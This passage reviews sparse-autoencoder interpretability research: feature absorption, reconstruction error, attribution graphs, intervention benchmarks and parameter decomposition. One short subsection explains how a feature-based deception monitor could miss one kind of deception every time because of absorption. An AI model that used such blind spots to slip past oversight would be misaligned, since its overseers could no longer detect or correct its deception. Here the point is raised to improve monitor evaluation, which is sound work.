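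Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary undivided and add a penalty calculated over a batch of tokens. For each feature, their method, C²R, finds the feature with the most similar decoder direction. It measures each feature's size as the square root of its summed squared activations, adds the two sizes, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the directions. Suppose a batch contains 20 words like "snake" and 5 occurrences of "short". The L1 penalty is 30 for separate features and 27.1 with absorption, so minimising it favours absorption. The summed sizes are 7.24 for separate features and 7.63 with absorption, so minimising them favours separate features. Multiplying by the squared cosine widens the gap, because the cosine is 0 for separate features and 0.71 with absorption.

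The table shows their results for dictionaries with an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier design that directly penalises similar decoder directions. The output score is 1 if replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero.

| Design | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Output score, Gemma-2-2B |
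|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.9628 |

Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it reduces absorption without harming reconstruction. But Matryoshka has the least absorption on Gemma and Llama, and its loss in output score is small. On Gemma, the difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the uncertainty over five training runs. C²R may also suppress distinct concepts whose directions are similar. All the absorption scores are for first-letter features, so they don't measure how often features for other concepts fail to respond when the concept is present.

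*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning features to parents and allowing a feature to be active only if its parent is. In GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as with Matryoshka SAEs and reconstruction was better, but many features were never active.

A parent feature that is always active alongside its child may still represent an unrelated concept. In one Tree SAE, a feature for time words such as "today" was also weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. If any activation counted as a detection, the time feature would produce false positives on political text. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that a true parent's direction must also help reconstruct the child's concept.

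### Using a feature as a detector

Because of absorption, an inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent. The misses are also systematic. In the synthetic example, the general feature's recall was 80 percent overall but zero for inputs with the specific property. A monitor that uses a general deception feature could likewise work on most examples but miss one kind of deception every time, because that kind has its own feature. To find such gaps, its user would need to measure recall separately for each kind of deception, using labelled examples.

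Partial absorption can cause a miss when an alarm threshold is used, because the weakened activation may fall below it. TopK SAEs also miss concepts because of what Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. A feature with a positive score is set to zero if k other features score higher, so its response depends on what else is in the passage. BatchTopK SAEs avoid this after training by using a fixed threshold.

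One remedy is to treat the concept as present when either the general feature or any feature that has absorbed it is active, but the absorbing features are hard to recognise. The layer-3 feature looks like a detector for the word "short", and its strongest examples give no sign that it also represents the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found its role by comparing it with a probe, but this requires labelled data, and the probe could then serve as the detector instead. They suggest that a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder directions might reveal absorption without labels, though such a mismatch can have other causes.

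## How much of the model's behaviour do the features preserve?

Absorption moves information from one feature to another, but the dictionary still contains it. An SAE also loses some information entirely. To measure the effect of this loss, researchers replace a layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

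### Three measures that can disagree

Explained variance measures how closely the reconstructions match the activation vectors. If h̄ is the average activation vector, it equals

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0.

Loss recovered depends on the model's predictions instead. A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token in advance. Researchers average this loss for the original model, for the model with the SAE inserted, and for a model in which they have ablated the layer, usually by setting its activations to zero. Then

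loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Output divergence compares all the predicted probabilities, not just the one for the correct token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the original model gives token i and qᵢ is the probability the model with the SAE gives it. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical.

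Loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the SAE and 10.0 with the layer zeroed. The SAE then recovers 6.7/7.0, or 96 percent. But a rise of 0.3 is large for a language model, because it typically multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. The score is high only because zeroing the layer raises the loss so much. If setting the activations to their average gave a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would recover only 1.7/2.0, or 85 percent. Shi and colleagues warn that published scores use both kinds of ablation and are not comparable. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) avoids the problem by dividing the rise in loss by the original loss, which gives 10 percent here.

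Researchers can also judge a rise in loss by converting it into training compute. Loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so they can estimate how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE. If a developer needs ten times as much compute to get from 3.3 to 3.0, the SAE in the example makes the model only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that reconstruction errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments did as much harm as cutting the model's pretraining compute to 10 percent.

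The loss can also stay the same while the predictions change. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and the SAE swaps the last two probabilities. The loss is unchanged, but the output divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or about 0.42.

All of these measures test one token at a time, after the correct preceding text. When a model writes a reply, one changed token can alter everything that follows. If an SAE left each chosen token unchanged 98 percent of the time, and each change were independent, a 100-token reply would have a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of staying the same. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* notes that researchers have not adequately measured this effect on generated text.

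Explained variance can be a poor guide to how well features preserve a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer varies along two directions. The first has a variance of 9 but no effect on later layers, and the second has a variance of 1 and determines the prediction. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction explains 90 percent of the variance but ruins the predictions. Reconstructing only the second would preserve them, despite explaining just 10 percent of the variance.

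Shi and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on a model's vectors for concepts. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into a small part, built from directions that make particular words more likely, and a remainder. The small part held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's small part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainders. Directions chosen for their influence on words should have a large effect on the output, but an SAE trained to explain variance is penalised little for getting such a small part wrong.

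### What is in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error h − ĥ, often called the "dark matter" of SAEs, can be substantial. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether this error has structure. For published SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation vector, using 150,000 vectors to fit it and about 97,000 others to test it. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which they summarise as about half. A separate linear readout explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Shi and colleagues add that the first range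 is an average over coordinates, which is not quite the same as a share of the total error.

Missing features would produce this pattern. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction w and strength ρ, the error contains ρw, and a linear readout of the activation vector can estimate ρ. The error's length is also predictable. If the missing features are nearly at right angles to each other and each has a strength of 0 or 1, the squared length is roughly the number of them that are present. Part of the pattern could instead come from SAEs underestimating the strength of features they do have. But uniform shrinkage alone would make the error point in the same direction as the activation vector, and the predicted error's cosine with that vector was only about 0.5.

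The part that the linear map cannot predict behaves differently. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable error but left the rest almost unchanged, provided that L0 stayed the same. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of n features as

0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317

This gives about 31 percent for 16,000 features and 22 percent for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6 percent for any dictionary size, though that limit is extrapolated. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

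Engels and colleagues suspected that the unpredictable part of the SAE error contains few missing features, so they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and the unpredictable part could still contain ordinary features that a linear map fails to predict. However, a better encoder lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and barely changed the unpredictable part.

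The unpredictable part of the error also harms the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored. If the fitted curve is right, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the damage.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same length. This seemed to suggest that SAEs systematically lose the information that matters most.

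The result depends on how the random errors are chosen. Gurnee's were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activation vectors vary far more along some directions than others, so these errors may fall mostly along directions that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test with more realistic errors. Each error was the difference between two activation vectors from unrelated text, scaled to the length of the SAE's error and added to the original vector. If activation vectors are sums of feature directions, this difference is a mixture of those directions.

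The original finding held for uniform noise, but the realistic errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was close at layer 6, but at some other layers a gap remained that Lee and Heimersheim could not explain. SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, but they are still about as harmful as random mixtures of real features, as one would expect if the errors contain features that the model uses.

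Reconstructions also resembled real activation vectors in a different test. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving one activation vector towards another in small steps and recording where the effect on the model grew fastest. On average this happened at step 41.1 for real targets, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of them, and 52.5 for random targets. The slight delay for reconstructions suggests that they are missing some information.

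### Training an SAE on the model's predictions

If accurate predictions are the goal, an SAE can train on them directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the requirement to reconstruct the activation vector. Their end-to-end SAE minimises

output divergence + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

During training, the SAE's output passes through the rest of the frozen model, and the SAE learns from the resulting change in the model's predictions. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The model's loss without an SAE was 3.139.

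| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same rise in loss, the end-to-end SAE uses fewer than half as many active features as an ordinary SAE. Giving ordinary SAEs larger dictionaries or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the gap. One reason is that ordinary SAEs devote features to variation that has little effect on the output. At one point in the model, the direction of highest variance had almost no effect on predictions after the first token. According to Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, while an end-to-end variant used two.

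Although the end-to-end SAE kept the model's predictions similar, it reconstructed the activations of every later layer much worse than the ordinary SAE did, so the model was reaching those predictions through different intermediate steps. Braun and colleagues therefore built the version in the table's last row, which also penalises errors in the later layers. This version kept most of the gain, and its errors in late layers were about as small as the ordinary SAE's. Its features were at least as interpretable as the ordinary SAE's, but both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

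A small rise in loss is weaker evidence for an end-to-end SAE than for an ordinary one, because the end-to-end SAE was trained to minimise it. Braun and colleagues reply that SAEs are meant to explain the model's performance, so it is reasonable to optimise for that. An independent test by Lee and Heimersheim was less favourable to end-to-end SAEs. They added single feature directions to activation vectors where those features were inactive, and found that end-to-end features changed the model's predictions no more than ordinary ones did. However, they compared SAEs with similar L0, which may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs because those explain more of the model's performance at the same L0.

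### Error nodes

Researchers who trace how features produce an answer cannot simply ignore the reconstruction error, because the model may stop working without it. They usually treat the error as an extra unit. Since

h = Dz + c + (h − ĥ)

a model that receives all three terms behaves exactly as before. The last term is called an error node. Researchers can measure its influence on the output just as they do for a feature, but it has no description.

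In their work on sparse feature circuits, described by Shi and colleagues, Marks and colleagues (2025) inserted SAEs into Pythia-70M, estimated how much each feature and error node affected a task, and kept the units with the largest effects. For matching verbs to subjects, about 100 units accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues later attributed most of this contrast to the choice of neurons.

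The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21 out of 1. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features they could describe worked only in combination with these nodes, which they could not describe.

### Replacing many layers at once

A test of one SAE covers only one layer. Explaining how a model gets from prompt to answer requires substitutes for many layers, and their errors can build up. For example, if 17 substitutes each independently preserved the model's top prediction 96 percent of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only about 50 percent of the time.

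*Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder for this purpose. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ}z₁ + D_{2→ℓ}z₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ}z_ℓ

Here z₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and D_{1→ℓ} holds the directions that those features write to layer ℓ. Because one feature can write to several layers, the transcoder doesn't need to repeat it in each layer. Given an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. If the original model builds up the concept over several layers,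 this shortcut hides that process.

A replacement model built this way keeps the original attention layers, which move information between tokens. In an 18-layer model with 17 MLP layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model using this transcoder made the same top prediction as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so including easier tokens would probably have raised the figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a higher reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

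To study a particular prompt, researchers use a local replacement model, which adds an error node for each token and layer and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their original values. This model reproduces the original output on that prompt exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds the same kind of model for image generators, where the stored errors also guarantee an unchanged output.

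### How much of a graph runs through features?

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph runs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying their first letters to the answer "DAG".

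Two scores measure how much such a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute size of each connection, rescaled so that the connections into each node add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of the input to nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes, with more weight on stronger paths.

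Long paths lower the replacement score. If every node got 80 percent of its input from features or tokens, completeness would be 0.8 at any depth, but only 64 percent of the influence would avoid errors over two steps and 41 percent over four. This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders improve the replacement score far more than completeness. The table shows the figures from *Circuit Tracing* and newer ones from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which introduced open software for training these transcoders.

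| Model | Substitute | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | One transcoder per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer model | Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer transcoder | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Draye and colleagues used about a million features for Llama and report an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8. Their transcoders appear to reconstruct the layers less accurately than the one for the 18-layer model, yet they get better graph scores. This shows that reconstruction error is a poor substitute for the graph scores, but it does not prove that the newer transcoders are more faithful, because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues also tried training on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable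 and noisy.

These scores apply to full graphs, which are far too large to read, so researchers prune the graphs and count everything they remove as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model picks "B" because a feature marks that option as correct, but not how the model recognised the right answer.

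A good average score can also hide complete failures. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, a user scrambles the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what triggered the refusal. Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried on this model.

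## Does the model use the features in the way their labels suggest?

Testing whether a dictionary preserves a model's predictions evaluates the dictionary as a whole, so it can pass even if some of its labels are wrong. A feature labelled "France" could be active on every mention of France and help to reconstruct the activation vector, even if later layers don't use it or use it for something else. To test how the model uses a feature, researchers change it and compare the effect with what they would expect from the label.

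### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about features, each of which needs its own evidence. The table pairs each claim with a test that would support it.

| Claim | Supporting test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Represented: the activation vector carries information about the property | Some decoder predicts the property better than a guess made without the vector | The prediction may be inaccurate, or need an unusually powerful decoder |
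| Accessible: a stated kind of decoder reads the property accurately | A linear probe reaches a chosen R² on new text | Several sets of directions may fit the activations equally well |
| Identified: the extracted direction is the underlying one | The method recovers known directions from synthetic data | The rest of the dictionary may lose information that the model needs |
| Substitutable: the reconstruction can replace the activation vector | The model behaves the same after the replacement | The test covers all features at once, so any one of them may have no effect |
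| Causally used: the feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | Ablation or steering changes the behaviour, and the steps leading to it, as predicted | The account may fit only the interventions already tried |
| Mechanistically explained: the account matches the computation | The account predicts the results of new interventions, both inside the model and in its output | Untried interventions may still give surprises |

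A higher claim doesn't always imply the lower ones. For example, a layer's neurons, used as a dictionary, can perfectly replace the layer's activations without identifying any underlying feature. In the earlier examples, the two features stored in one number are represented but not linearly accessible, and "both A and B" in a random network is accessible but not used.

### Ablation and steering

Let zᵢ be a feature's activation on a token, z̄ᵢ its average activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. The usual interventions on the activation vector h are

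ablation to zero: h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

ablation to the average: h′ = h − (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)dᵢ

steering with strength α: h′ = h + αdᵢ

The researcher then runs the rest of the model on h′ and measures the change in behaviour. Because these formulas edit the original vector, they preserve the reconstruction error, as an error node does.

Ablation tests whether the model's output on a given input depends on a feature, and steering tests whether adding the feature is enough to produce an effect. The two can give different results, for example when a model answers "Paris" whenever at least one of two features is active. If both are active, ablating either one doesn't change the answer, but adding either one when both are absent does. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

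Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with dᵢ, adding 10dᵢ also moves the vector 3 units along that direction. A strong push can take h′ outside the range of normal activation vectors, and a weaker one can too if the property's values lie along a curve. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by setting a feature to the value it takes on another real input. The edit then also has a known correct output, so it can be scored.

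### Editing a name in a sentence

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran such tests on the GPT-2 small task mentioned earlier in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) had already traced how it does this. Some attention heads detect which name is repeated and where, and later heads copy the other name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear.

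They used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary as a reference. If a is an activation vector from one of the attention heads, the feature for the recipient "Mary" is

u(Mary) = average of a over sentences with recipient Mary − average of a over all sentences

Adding a sentence's three features to the overall average ā approximates a. To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Mike).

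SAEs then had to pass the same tests as this dictionary. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on the task's own sentences and others on general web text. They measured performance by the logit difference m, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, which averaged about 3.3 in the intact model. The test of approximation has two parts:

sufficiency = m(â) / m(a)

necessity = 1 − |m(ā + a − â) − m(ā)| / |m(a) − m(ā)|

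Sufficiency measures how well the model performs with the reconstruction â. Necessity measures how much the model loses when it receives only the average and the reconstruction error. For example, if m is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the average plus the error, necessity is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3), or 0.8. The remaining 0.2 reflects task information that the features did not capture. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did well on both measures when trained on the task's sentences, but not when trained on web text.

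To test control, Makelov and colleagues removed one SAE feature and added another, choosing the pair that brought the activation closest to its value in a sentence with the desired attribute. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did when given the activation from that sentence. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Without this check, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could score perfectly by replacing the whole reconstruction in one edit.

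ReLU SAEs were much worse at this than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) were more pessimistic in the first version of the paper, where they tested only ReLU SAEs. They often had to change 32 or more features in SAEs trained on web text to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task's sentences whose decoder directions were random and frozen.

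The good results for control come from SAEs trained only on sentences built from templates. The TopK SAEs also had exactly three active features, to match the three known attributes. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know how many to choose.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether features could be interpreted by comparing the sentences that activate each feature with sets defined by the attributes, such as all sentences in which John is the recipient. Many features matched one of these sets with an F1 above 0.8. The labels also partly predicted the features' effects. In the 2024 experiments, removing features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often caused much of the performance loss that came from removing all the task information, and keeping only those features often preserved much of the performance. Edits restricted to features with the right labels were not much worse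 than edits that could use any feature.

The SAE dictionaries missed some things that the model uses. At one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name affected the answer about equally. But SAEs trained with many different settings found features for recipients and few for repeated names. The recipients' directions in the supervised dictionary were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more features for repeated names appeared. A small difference in length can therefore cause an SAE to miss a property that affects the model's answer.

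### Changing one fact about a city

An edit can have the intended effect and also change other things. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The attributes for cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method proposes a set of features for "continent". The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but sets those features to the values they take in a sentence about Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes correctly and how often the other attributes stay the same, as in the causal editing test for frozen SAEs.

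The table shows results in percent for Llama 2 7B, on entities and prompt templates that the methods had not trained on.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

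DAS trains a small set of directions so that swapping the values along them gives the desired answer. The multi-task version also trains them so that the swap leaves other attributes unchanged. "Selected neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, chosen by similar training.

An edit that did nothing would again score about 50 percent, so the SAE was slightly worse than leaving the model unedited. However, the comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage. DAS trained on the same kind of edit that the benchmark tests, while the SAE learned its features from unlabelled text, and a linear classifier selected them for how well they predicted an attribute, not for whether editing them changed it. The SAE's reconstruction error can also impair the model's answers.

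None of the supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, so a perfect score may be impossible. It may be reasonable for a model to link country and language, since moving Paris to Japan would ordinarily change the language spoken there.

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, removes one of the SAEs' disadvantages by selecting SAE features by their effect on the answer. It also covers intermediate steps of a calculation, such as carrying a one, which 17 + 25 requires and 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher runs the model on the first sum with the "carry" features set to their values from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. DAS again did best, and features from published SAEs were no better than individual coordinates of the activation vector.

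Directions may also be too limited to represent some of these variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions did substantially better in a competition based on the benchmark. But a flexible nonlinear function can do part of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model stores the variable in that form.

### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

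Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, not the effect of its decoder direction, and the two can differ even when both are learned. Suppose a feature is active on the word "San" and makes "Francisco" more likely to come next. The label "the word San" would accurately describe when the feature is active, but someone who relied on it to steer the model would wrongly expect the feature to make "San" more likely.

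*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions written from activating text generally fail to capture the effects of steering with individual features. The paper proposes two ways to describe a feature by its output. One amplifies the feature and lists the tokens that become more likely. The other multiplies the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation vector into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Neither requires a search for activating text. These descriptions predicted effects on the output better than those written from activating text, and combining the two kinds gave the best results for both inputs and outputs.

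The same problem occurs with images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one SAE feature's direction inside its image encoder, and asked the model what it saw. For one feature, the model described thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. The description based on the images that activated the feature most strongly was of a bird on a branch, presumably because those images often contained birds.

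Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features of Google's Gemma 3 whose descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in score. When the describing model saw the top images with the active regions highlighted, it mistook a background feature for an animal in 125 cases. The rate would be lower in a random sample. To compare the methods more broadly, they generated images from each description and measured the probability that one of these images activates the feature more than a random image does. The probability was 0.675 for descriptions from steering, 0.791 for those from top images and 0.838 for those from both. This test favours labels based on inputs, because it measures what activates a feature rather than what the feature does.

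### The right output by a different method

Even a feature with a correct label and a real effect in the replacement model may correspond to nothing in the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen with a transcoder. The layer to be imitated returns the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons when trained on random sparse inputs. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p, and the features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they did not activate on p. The transcoder had therefore memorised p, while the layer processes p like any other input.

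The new feature reduces the sparsity penalty because the transcoder needs only one active feature to handle p instead of three. In Olah's experiments, such features appeared when the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty was high enough.

The transcoder's output on p is correct, but changing the input slightly shows that its explanation is wrong. Suppose the memorising feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three. A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

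Since the layer and the transcoder respond differently to small changes, their Jacobians differ. Olah added a penalty on this difference to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

The memorising feature disappeared, though some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can partly evade the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable in a model with superposition, because the Jacobian then includes interference between features.

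Olah presents these results as preliminary, and they don't show how often real transcoders memorise in this way. Language models do memorise some passages, so a feature for a repeated passage could be faithful. Shabalin and Piotrowski found low agreement between Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that the concern extends beyond toy models but doesn't show that memorisation is the cause.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

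A transcoder can invent a mechanism because it has its own weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights that the model already has. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that training keeps small:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the activation vector along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that use overlapping directions.

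A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale g from 0 to 1. The method multiplies every subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1. Training penalizes both changes in the model's predictions under these edits and large importance values. An additional penalty on frequent use makes subcomponents less likely to serve several purposes. In some earlier decompositions, a subcomponent had two unrelated roles, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

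Adversarial parameter decomposition requires that the subcomponents rated unimportant can be removed in any combination, not just all together, without changing the output. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one does, so both count as important. This requirement also makes memorisation harder. Otherwise, a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example and reproduce each output by switching on only the right one. If the others can be partly on as well, they make the output wrong. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

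Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The table shows the model's loss without the remainder Δ. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
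|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, their method raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units did. Part of this advantage came from training their method on the model's predictions and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When both were trained on the same objective, their method was no longer consistently better, though its results depended less on which objective the test used. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features if importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

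The method also splits attention layers, which a transcoder for MLP layers does not. One pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

The decomposition is still far from meeting its own requirement. A search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents produced an output divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 3.8 after 80. After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, and the search had destroyed the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is not desirable, since a search can add up tiny amounts of noise from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

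For example, the model should complete the prompt "< u , v" with ">". One explanation of this behavior consists of just 14 subcomponents, which give the right answer when everything else is off. Two of them clearly matter in the original model, because removing both lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. But the set of 14 failed completely when a search could switch other subcomponents partly back on.

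Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to use a label to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent active at the start of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons and more elsewhere. They chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons, so it favoured the edit.

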